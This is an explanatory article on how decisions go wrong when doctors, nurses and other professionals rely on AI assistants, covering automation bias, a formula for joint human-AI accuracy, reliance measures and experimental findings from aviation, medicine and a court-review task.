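# How decisions go wrong when people rely on conversational AI assistants in high-stakes work

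## What it means for a person and an AI assistant to decide together

A conversational AI assistant is a computer system that people converse with in ordinary written or spoken language. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on very large collections of writing to generate text. Doctors, nurses, intelligence analysts and other people who make serious decisions now use these assistants to summarise records, look for explanations and draft plans. The person normally gives final approval, as when a doctor signs a prescription or an analyst signs an assessment. The decision is still joint, because it depends on what the person asked, what the assistant answered and how the person used the answer.

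Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying joint decisions of this kind decades before language models, mostly with pilots and industrial plant operators. Most of the terms that researchers now apply to AI come from this work.

### Basic terms

*Decision support* is any system that informs or advises while a person keeps the formal power to decide. An example is a screen on a hospital ward that shows each patient's risk of deteriorating overnight, while the nurse chooses whom to check first. A *conversational assistant* can serve the same purpose, as when a junior doctor asks it whether a patient with failing kidneys can take a certain painkiller and reads a paragraph in reply.

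*Reliance* is what a person does with advice, whether they follow, check or ignore it. A nurse who looks up a suggested dose in the hospital's drug guide before giving it relies on the suggestion less than a colleague who gives the dose at once.

*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice when one would or could have decided correctly without it. For example, a doctor over-relies if she had planned to stop a patient's blood thinner before an operation but continues it because an assistant wrongly recommended that. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring correct advice that would have fixed one's own error, as when a doctor dismisses an accurate warning that two drugs interact and prescribes both.

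A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, for example when a nurse gives ten times the proper dose because the assistant misplaced a decimal point. An *omission error* is failing to notice or act on something because the system did not flag it, for example when a ward team doesn't repeat a patient's potassium test because the assistant's summary left out the last, abnormal result.

Commission errors and over-reliance overlap but are not the same. A nurse who follows an AI assistant's wrong dose for an unfamiliar drug that she cannot look up makes a commission error, but she might well have got the dose wrong alone. Researchers need to know what the person would have decided without the advice to establish over-reliance. In many experiments, they therefore collect a first answer before showing the advice, or include a second group that never sees it.

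### Four decades of research on automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the basic difficulty when the typical user of decision support worked in a control room. Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the jobs they could not automate. The operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails. But studies of vigilance had already found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. The system therefore needs an alarm to detect failures, and somebody must notice when the alarm breaks. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines an irony in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that makes the problem larger.

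Bainbridge's argument about checking applies most directly to AI advice. If a plant installs a computer because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which is a poor test if the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. She also cited a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. She argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be controlled.

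Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for human interaction with automation in 1997. *Use* is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. *Misuse* is over-reliance on it, and *disuse* is neglect of it. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. They traced much disuse to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who ignored how rare the condition was. Suppose that in a hypothetical hospital one patient in a hundred is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that an alarm sounds for 90 per cent of those patients and 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 patients, it sounds correctly for 9 and falsely for 99, so a nurse who answers it finds sepsis about once in twelve alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms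 but miss more cases.

Researchers have studied misuse most closely in cockpits. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) hoped that a person and an automated aid would form a high-performing team, but they reported that the aid often cut short the decision-making of even very experienced people. They called this *automation bias*, the use of automated cues as a substitute for actively seeking and weighing information, and they divided the resulting errors into errors of omission and errors of commission.

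Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment from the same research group that measured both. In the 1990s, eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid, a simple program that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges were always right. On six events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and all but one student followed at least one.

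The aid nevertheless helped on balance. Students who had it averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the others, because they gained about eleven on the events with correct prompts and lost about six on the remaining twelve. They also underestimated its reliability, putting it at around 82 per cent when it was 94. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow wrong advice because they think too highly of its source. Alberdi et al. (2009), writing about alerting systems in health care, object to the term "over-reliance" for a related reason. They argue that it can mislead people about the causes, and that it steers them towards training and new procedures that address only some of those causes. Whatever the students believed about the aid, they may have stopped scanning the gauges once prompts made scanning seem unnecessary.

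Professionals did no better in one trial. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press article based partly on an interview with Skitka, describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert display showed a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all of them shut an engine down, though they then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots in cockpits with electronic displays also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared, so interviewing the person who made an error may produce a false account of it. Imposing accountability on these pilots had no significant effect. Those who said they felt accountable did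 check more and make fewer errors, but this may only be because careful pilots feel accountable.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguished trust from reliance. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. Either can occur without the other, for instance when an operator trusts a system but has no time to engage it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They call trust beyond that level *overtrust* and trust below it *distrust*. Their term *specificity*, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of a system, is useful for AI. A doctor who accepts an assistant's drug doses because she has seen it write excellent discharge letters has trust of low specificity. Lee and See thought that trust guides reliance most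 when a machine is too complex for its user to understand fully, as every language model is.

Writing on AI uses the older vocabulary more or less unchanged. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, for example, blames automation bias for harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

### From the alarm to the chat assistant

Decision support systems were changing well before conversational assistants appeared. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) reports that systems from the 1970s to the 1990s mostly collated and presented information, while those of the 2000s recommended decisions. In both periods, a designer decided in advance what the system was for. The table compares such a system with a conversational assistant.

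| | Alarm or risk score | Conversational assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Range of questions | One, or a few, fixed at design | Almost anything the user can put into words |
| Form of output | A sound, a number or a category | Connected prose, often with reasons and references |
| Who frames the problem | The designer, before any patient arrives | Mainly the user, afresh in each conversation |
| Error rate | Measurable for a defined group of patients, though it can shift between hospitals | Usually unknown for the question at hand; varies with wording and model version |
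| Likeness to a colleague | Slight | Considerable: it takes turns, answers objections and may write as "I" |

Omission errors look different when an assistant waits for questions. A sepsis score runs on every patient, including those nobody suspects of having sepsis, and its omission error is failing to raise an alert. An assistant that waits for questions can leave out something important even when its answer is correct. A doctor who asks only how to treat a patient's pneumonia may get a correct answer and still not learn that the patient has a clot in the lung.

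Prose is also harder to accept or reject than a category. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a face recognition system at an airport returns "match" or "mismatch", and the agent approves or overrules it. A paragraph about a patient may contain eight claims, one of them wrong, and the reader has to find the error.

A hospital can measure a risk score's error rate by testing it on last year's patients. A language model's score on a fixed set of exam questions measures its performance only on those questions, and the doctor at the bedside has typed a different one. An assistant's resemblance to a colleague also affects trust. Lee and See reported that the phrase "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users of a program, while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this".

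Language models have difficulty meeting Bainbridge's demand for obvious failure because of how they produce text. A model builds an answer one word or fragment of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, given the text so far, and the program selects one, usually a likely one. Training fits these probabilities to the patterns of existing writing, and further training favours answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. Nothing in this procedure requires checking the finished sentence against the facts. Where the training text repeated a fact often, the likely continuation is usually true. For a rarely used drug, the model may reproduce the usual form of a dosing instruction (a number, a unit, an interval, a caution about the kidneys) but get the dose wrong because it has little information about the correct number. Researchers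 call such statements *hallucinations*. Many assistants now search documents before answering, which prevents some of these errors, but the model still writes the final text and can misreport what the search returned.

### Teammate or tool

Some writers propose treating an AI assistant as a colleague because it answers somewhat as one would. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary for business leaders, advises them to introduce AI like a new employee, starting with minor tasks so that staff learn its limits and where it is likely to fail. It also claims that an AI treated as a teammate is more likely to become one. Starting with minor tasks is sensible whether or not the AI is called a teammate, but the commentary does not support its claim about teammates by comparing organisations that used the term with those that did not.

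Cohen and colleagues use the word *teamness* for the extent to which a result arises from interaction between a person and an AI and cannot be divided into separate contributions from each. A pair can have this property even if the person regards the AI as an object. As an example of what teamness may achieve, they cite amateur chess players who, working with computers in 2005, defeated both grandmasters and chess programs. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, so the example shows that a joint advantage can exist but not how long it lasts.

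Cohen and colleagues also report the opposing view, that presenting AI as a teammate creates dangerous or misleading expectations and that designers should aim for "supertools". One proposed explanation of automation bias gives this view some support. According to Aviation Today, people generally put in less effort in a group than alone, and they do the same when a computer is part of the group. Cohen and colleagues reply that the objection confuses how a person sees the AI with how the two actually work together. People say "please" to a machine and hold back criticism of it, but afterwards describe it as an inanimate thing. The researchers grant that people are probably more inclined to see an AI as a teammate when it acts like a human, and that the evidence linking this perception to better team decisions is mixed.

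*AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 recent works and concludes that current systems remain largely passive tools. It attributes this to designers' preoccupation with explaining outputs, and calls for systems that adapt to the user and can negotiate who decides what. But two of these works suggest that an AI system can be a better partner when it behaves less like a person. In one, on aligning medical images, an AI aid built closely into the task improved precision and specificity while users' trust stayed level. In the other, conversational explanations raised trust and strengthened over-reliance.

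The word "teammate" fits an AI worst when it comes to responsibility. A pharmacist who recommends a wrong dose can explain the reasoning, answer to a professional body and lose a licence. RAND's commentary, though enthusiastic, accepts that an AI is not a moral agent. It calls for every system to have one documented human owner, not a committee, who answers for its failures.

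## How joint performance is calculated and measured

Measuring how well a person decides with an AI assistant's help requires a set of cases with known correct answers and three scores on those cases: how often the person is right alone, how often the assistant is right alone, and how often the person's final decision is right after seeing the assistant's advice. The first two scores are *standalone performance*, and the third is *joint performance*. The person and assistant achieve *complementarity* when their joint performance is better than both standalone scores.

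### The formula

Suppose that the assistant is right in a share *a* of cases. Let *r* be the person's final accuracy on those cases, and let *s* be the person's final accuracy on the rest, where the advice is wrong. Then:

joint accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·s

A person who accepts all advice has r = 1 and s = 0, so joint accuracy equals *a*, the accuracy of the assistant alone. Rejecting correct advice lowers *r*, and resisting wrong advice raises *s*.

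Finding out whether the assistant helps also requires the person's unaided accuracy. Call this *h1* on the cases the assistant gets right and *h0* on the cases it gets wrong. Unaided accuracy is then a·h1 + (1 − a)·h0. Subtracting it from joint accuracy shows that the assistant helps when:

a(r − h1) > (1 − a)(h0 − s)

The left side is the accuracy the person gains from correct advice, and the right side is the accuracy they lose by following wrong advice.

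A different condition determines whether the pair beats the assistant. Since the assistant's own accuracy is *a*, the pair does better when:

(1 − a)s > a(1 − r)

A person working with an assistant outperforms the assistant alone when the share of cases in which the person ends up right despite wrong advice is larger than the share in which the person ends up wrong despite right advice. Complementarity requires the pair to outperform both the assistant alone and the person alone, and many pairs outperform only the person.

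For a conversational assistant, *a* varies with what the user types, which is one reason benchmark scores have failed to predict how well real people perform with one.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a hospital pharmacist judges whether each of 1,000 prescriptions is safe. An assistant is right about 900 of them, so a = 0.90. Working alone, the pharmacist is right on 80 per cent of those 900 (h1 = 0.80) and on 70 per cent of the other 100 (h0 = 0.70). With the assistant's advice, her accuracy rises to 95 per cent on the 900 (r = 0.95) and falls to 25 per cent on the 100 (s = 0.25).

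| Correct decisions | Assistant right (900 cases) | Assistant wrong (100 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 720 | 70 | 790 |
| Pharmacist with assistant | 855 | 25 | 880 |
| Assistant alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |

The pharmacist makes 90 more correct decisions with the assistant than without it, because she gains 135 where its advice is right and loses 45 where it is wrong. But the pair still gets 20 fewer right than the assistant alone, because she corrects its wrong advice 25 times and makes the wrong decision 45 times when its advice is right.

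So far every error has counted equally. On the 100 prescriptions that the assistant gets wrong, the pharmacist's errors rise from 30 to 75 when she uses it. Suppose that each of these errors does ten times as much harm as an error on the other 900, perhaps because the assistant tends to fail on rare and dangerous drug combinations. Working alone, she makes 180 ordinary errors and 30 of the more harmful ones, for a total harm of 180 + (30 × 10) = 480. With the assistant she makes 45 ordinary errors and 75 of the more harmful ones, for a total of 45 + (75 × 10) = 795. The assistant therefore raises her accuracy by nine percentage points but increases the total harm by about two-thirds.

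The assistant removes 135 ordinary errors and adds 45 serious ones, so the pair breaks even with the pharmacist working alone when a serious error does 3 times the harm of an ordinary one. Above that ratio, the pharmacist does the least harm working without the assistant, and between 1.8 and 3 the pair does the least. The ratio also affects whether the hospital should keep the pharmacist in the process, because below 1.8 the assistant alone does the least harm.

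By the same calculation, the automated aid in Skitka's flying experiment helped students on balance. It would have done net harm if each error they made when the aid failed had been about twice as harmful as their other errors.

If the pharmacist's four accuracies stayed fixed, the assistant would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time to help. In practice they would not stay fixed, since people may check a more reliable assistant less. A hospital that installs a better model therefore can't assume that *s* will stay the same.

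### Why the overlap of errors matters

Two solo scores don't show whether the person and the assistant fail on the same cases. If the pharmacist always knew whose answer to choose, she would be right on every prescription that either of them would get right alone. Her accuracy would then be a + (1 − a)·h0, which is 97 per cent in the example.

This ceiling can change even when the solo scores do not. If the pharmacist is still right 79 per cent of the time overall but is wrong about all 100 of the prescriptions that the assistant gets wrong, no way of choosing between their answers can beat the assistant's 90 per cent. If she is right about all 100 instead, the ceiling is 100 per cent. A hospital may therefore do better with a slightly less accurate assistant whose mistakes its pharmacists can recognise than with a more accurate one whose mistakes they share.

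Errors tend to overlap when a case is hard for everyone, for instance because the patient's record is missing a test result. The ceiling assumes the pair picks one of two existing answers. Discussion can occasionally lead to a right answer that neither had at the start, which is one possible advantage of a conversational assistant over a risk score.

### Measures of reliance

Joint accuracy measures how well a person and an AI did together, but not how the person used the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured this use directly. In 20 of them, participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's advice and could revise.

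Suppose that the pharmacist works this way, recording her verdict on each of 1,000 prescriptions before she sees the assistant's. They disagree on 250. The assistant is right on 180 of these, and she accepts its verdict on 135 of the 180. She is right on the other 70 and keeps her own verdict on 25 of them. They agree on the remaining 750, where she changes nothing. Both are right on 720 of those and wrong on 30. The table shows the common measures calculated from these numbers.

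| Measure | Definition | Pharmacist's score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Share of all final decisions that match the advice | 93% |
| Switch fraction | Share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the assistant's answer | 72% |
| Over-reliance rate | Share of initial disagreements in which the person gives up a right answer for wrong advice | 18% |
| Under-reliance rate | Share of initial disagreements in which the person stays wrong despite right advice | 18% |
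| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Share of initial disagreements in which the final decision is right | 64% |
| Relative AI reliance | When the person starts wrong and the advice is right, how often the person accepts it | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | When the person starts right and the advice is wrong, how often the person holds out | 36% |

An agreement fraction of 93 per cent could belong to someone who checks a reliable assistant carefully or to someone who never checks. The equal rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are also misleading. Each represents 45 mistakes, but the pharmacist had 180 opportunities to benefit from correct advice and missed a quarter of them, while she had only 70 opportunities to resist wrong advice and missed nearly two-thirds. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, show this difference.

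Researchers define over-reliance differently. Ten of the 22 papers take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice, even if the person's own first answer was also wrong. A narrower definition excludes those cases. The pharmacist over-relies 75 times by the traditional definition and 45 times by the narrower one, so two experiments can report very different rates for identical behaviour.

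When a decision is a number, such as a dose or a probability, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A doctor who first thinks of 40 mg, reads a recommendation of 60 mg and settles on 55 mg has a weight of advice of 0.75. This measures only how much the advice influenced the doctor, so it would still be 0.75 if 60 mg were a dangerous dose.

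All these measures fit conversational assistants imperfectly. Most of the reviewed experiments had a fixed set of answers, so participants could accept or reject the advice, but a doctor who reads a paragraph may adopt some of its claims and ignore others. Raees and Papangelis describe measures for the open-ended output of generative AI as highly underexplored. Asking for a first answer also changes the task, because it makes people think about the case before they see the advice. In addition, 20 of the 22 papers relied on lay people or paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

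### What experiments find on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the paper converted their 370 results to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). A *g* of 0.5 means one condition did better by half a standard deviation.

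People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The typical pair therefore met the formula's condition for helping the person but not its conditions for complementarity.

Results differed greatly between experiments, and two factors explained part of the difference:

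- **Who was better alone.** When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54).
- **The kind of task.** Pairs lost accuracy when they chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but only 34 results came from such tasks and the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

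Whether the AI gave an explanation or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues use an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues to explain why relative ability matters. Participants did several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

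A rough calculation supports this. Assume that the errors of people and AI were independent, and that the pair was always right when both were right. Participants then chose the right answer in about 86 per cent of the bird cases where exactly one was right. For hotel reviews, the figure was about 60 per cent, which is better than chance but below the 69 per cent they would have reached in those cases by always siding with the AI. Both assumptions may be wrong, because the published averages don't show which cases the people and the AI each got right.

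More than 95 per cent of the AI systems in the meta-analysis gave input to a person who then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, so the negative average mostly reflects the first arrangement.

It may also reflect how little participants could learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions had been right. Joint results were better in experiments that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also received feedback and with losses when they did not. This is plausible, since people who never learn the outcome can't learn which explanations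 to trust. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and the reanalysis recommends experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older predictive models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. Again, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but underperformed whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the 2024 one, so these figures don't establish that the shortfall has grown.

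The comparison with the better of the person and the AI uses only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others did not test the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to −0.20. Pairs that divided the work did better on both comparisons, and people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but neither finding establishes a cause. The method is also a reason for caution, because AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they called a sanity check. A second AI system, from a different developer, found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes for its own sample of 30 papers, but different models can make similar mistakes.

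### An exception in a court task

These averages don't rule out good results on a particular task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which assisted reviewers gained more than they lost. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that brought a lawsuit when the other side doesn't respond. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys have about four minutes to check whether a debt collector's request for one meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely.

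The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model but was not a chat assistant. For each requirement, it displayed a verdict of "satisfied" or "not satisfied", a short explanation and quotations from the case file. Sixty-six law students, randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case.

Students with the tool were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and 26 per cent faster. Across the seven requirements the researchers scored, average accuracy was about 88 per cent for unaided students, 93 per cent for the tool alone and 94 per cent for students with the tool. Assisted students were more accurate than the tool on six requirements, usually by one or two points. They did worse only in checking whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, where they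 scored 91 per cent and the tool scored 93.

The students accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided students had avoided on the same cases. But they caught most of the tool's mistakes, and they gained more from its right answers than they lost to its wrong ones. The 2024 meta-analysis found the largest losses in decision tasks like this one, where the AI was better than people. One likely reason for the better result here is that a reader can check a quoted payment date much faster than find it in 55 pages of documents.

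The evidence that the tool helped students is stronger than the evidence for complementarity, because Worledge and colleagues did not show that assisted students' small advantage over the tool alone was statistically significant. Average accuracy also depends mostly on valid cases, which are far more common than defective ones. Of 11 evaluations with a defect serious enough to bar judgment, unaided students caught the defect in eight and assisted students in nine. The improvement was clearer for requests for too much money, where unaided students caught 11 of 18 and assisted students caught 17. Court staff with months of experience and less time per case might use the tool differently.

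### Testing nurses on an AI's good and bad predictions

An experiment that reports only an average may miss what happens when the AI is badly wrong. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment designed around this problem. The participants, 450 nursing students (mostly undergraduates) and 12 licensed nurses, had to monitor hospital patients remotely and recognise those who would soon need emergency care. The AI aid was not conversational.

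Each participant assessed ten patient cases, which TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), a summary from an Ohio State University research institute, describes as historical. Participants always saw the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the experiment compared four conditions:

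- no help from AI;
- a prediction, shown as the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care;
- annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition;
- the prediction and the annotations together.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

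More accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while the most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100 per cent. These figures are based on ratings of concern, not shares of correct decisions, so they can't be used directly in the formula for joint accuracy. But they show the same pattern as the pharmacist example, with large gains from right advice and larger losses from wrong advice.

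The annotations had very little effect, although they could have protected participants by highlighting data that contradicted a wrong prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Ohio State University quotes Rayo as saying it "swept everything else away". Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case, so the prediction's influence can't be explained by the algorithm always being the better judge.

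The large number of participants makes the overall pattern fairly convincing for students, but twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people from a misleading prediction. The study used only ten cases, so the findings about the worst predictions rest on very few patients. Clinical trials of language models show more directly what happens when the advice comes from a chat assistant.

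### Joint Activity Testing and its cost

Morey and colleagues used *Joint Activity Testing*, a procedure their laboratory has developed since 2020. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, an article for the website AI Frontiers, they object to evaluations that test people and AI separately or reduce the result to one average. They argue that frequent small benefits can come with rare but catastrophic failures.

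Evaluators choose a range of challenging cases on which the AI's performance is good, mediocre or bad. Intended users then work through the cases with and without the AI. The evaluators compare the users' results separately at each level of AI performance, which shows how quickly joint performance declines as the AI gets worse. A conventional test on typical cases might include almost none of the cases on which the AI fails.

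The procedure measures *r* and *s* in the formula but not *a*, because a test that deliberately includes many AI failures can't show how often the AI will fail on an actual ward. The hospital has to estimate that rate from its own patients and decide how much worse one kind of error is than another. It can then calculate whether the gains outweigh the losses, as in the pharmacist example.

Joint Activity Testing is demanding mainly because it takes people's time. A software test can run an AI on thousands of stored cases overnight, but Joint Activity Testing needs users to work through every case and someone to select the cases and establish the correct answers. The laboratory's studies usually have 20 to 30 participants. The nursing study reached 462 because it was connected to a course activity, which few hospitals could arrange with working nurses. Small studies can reveal a severe failure,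 but they give imprecise estimates of how often users will recover from it. A hospital would also need to repeat at least part of the test whenever it replaced the model, since a new version may fail on different cases.

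## Wrong advice accepted, omissions missed and right advice rejected

People who consult an assistant can accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. They can also miss something the advice leaves out, even if everything in it is correct. Most of the evidence on language models concerns people accepting wrong advice, partly because an experimenter can easily plant a wrong answer and count who repeats it.

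### Why people accept wrong advice

If a doctor asks an assistant about a breathless patient and reads that pneumonia is the most likely cause, that early suggestion can pull her later judgement towards it, an effect called *anchoring*. A mild fever may then seem to confirm pneumonia, even though it would fit several illnesses. The suggestion also takes up one of the few places in her working memory from the start. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that working memory holds about four items, which limits how many competing diagnoses a doctor can weigh at once.

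She is also likely to search less for contrary evidence, because she already has an explanation that fits and doesn't need to keep asking questions to find one. She may never ask about the long flight that would have made her suspect a clot in the lung. Doctors call this *premature closure*, and they are prone to it even without AI. The assistant makes it easier by supplying a plausible explanation before they have started looking for one.

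Checking the answer would catch many such errors, but it takes time in every case and finds an error in only a few. If an assistant is wrong in 5 per cent of its answers and each check takes three minutes, a doctor who checks everything spends an hour for each error she finds. If the assistant improves and is wrong in only 1 per cent, she spends five hours for each error. A doctor with a full waiting room can therefore have a sensible reason to stop checking, although some errors will then get through.

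Sánchez contrasts two patterns of reliance. In the calibrated pattern, doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting the system, treat its output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. In the uncalibrated pattern, the output anchors their judgement and they defer to it when they disagree. He presents these as ends of a continuum, not as two types of doctor that researchers have observed.

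In an experiment on mammograms, radiologists were far less accurate when an AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right, though experience gave some protection. In 2023, before most research on language models in medicine, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right on 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. This comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

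### Doctors trained to use AI critically

Those radiologists saw a suggested category. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors also accept errors from a language model when they know its weaknesses and can choose whether to consult it. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can and can't do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

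Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians received the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know each physician's group then scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

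Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the average loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large, or roughly 23 points before adjustment. The training therefore did not fully protect these physicians from the errors, but it may have reduced the loss. The trial can't settle this because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians who received the errors did worse than they would have done alone.

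### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps reasoning, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Their theory adds AI, as an external "System 3", to the familiar division of thought into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). System 3 can support or replace either of the other two.

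They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all. Participants solved seven short problems designed to make a wrong answer tempting. In a classic problem of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five. Participants with AI access could consult a chat assistant running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short justification.

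In the first experiment, with 359 people at a university laboratory, participants consulted the assistant on about half the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. The table shows how often people solved the problems in this experiment and in the third, which added rewards and feedback for some participants. The scores with an assistant include problems on which people chose not to consult it.

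| Problems solved | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Participants followed four in five of the assistant's wrong answers, but many of them would have made the same mistake alone. The group without an assistant failed more than half of the problems, and the planted answer was the one that tempts people anyway. If participants would otherwise have done as well as the unaided group on the problems they took to the assistant, its wrong answers led to roughly 27 fewer correct solutions per 100 such problems. In that case, only about a third of the accepted errors were over-reliance in the narrow sense, where the person would otherwise have been right.

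The assistant also raised average accuracy in the first experiment, from about 46 to 51 per cent, even though half of its answers were wrong. The formula for joint accuracy implies that it would have helped on average as long as more than about 36 per cent of its answers were right. People who find a task hard gain more from right answers and lose less from wrong ones.

It is harder to establish whether people stopped thinking, because the experiments recorded answers, and the same answer can come from mistaken thought or from no thought. Shaw and Nave counted participants as surrendering if they consulted the assistant and gave its wrong answer. That would include someone who worked out "ten cents" alone and then saw the assistant agree. Shaw and Nave also say that deferring is not always irrational, since it may be the best choice when a system is statistically better than the person.

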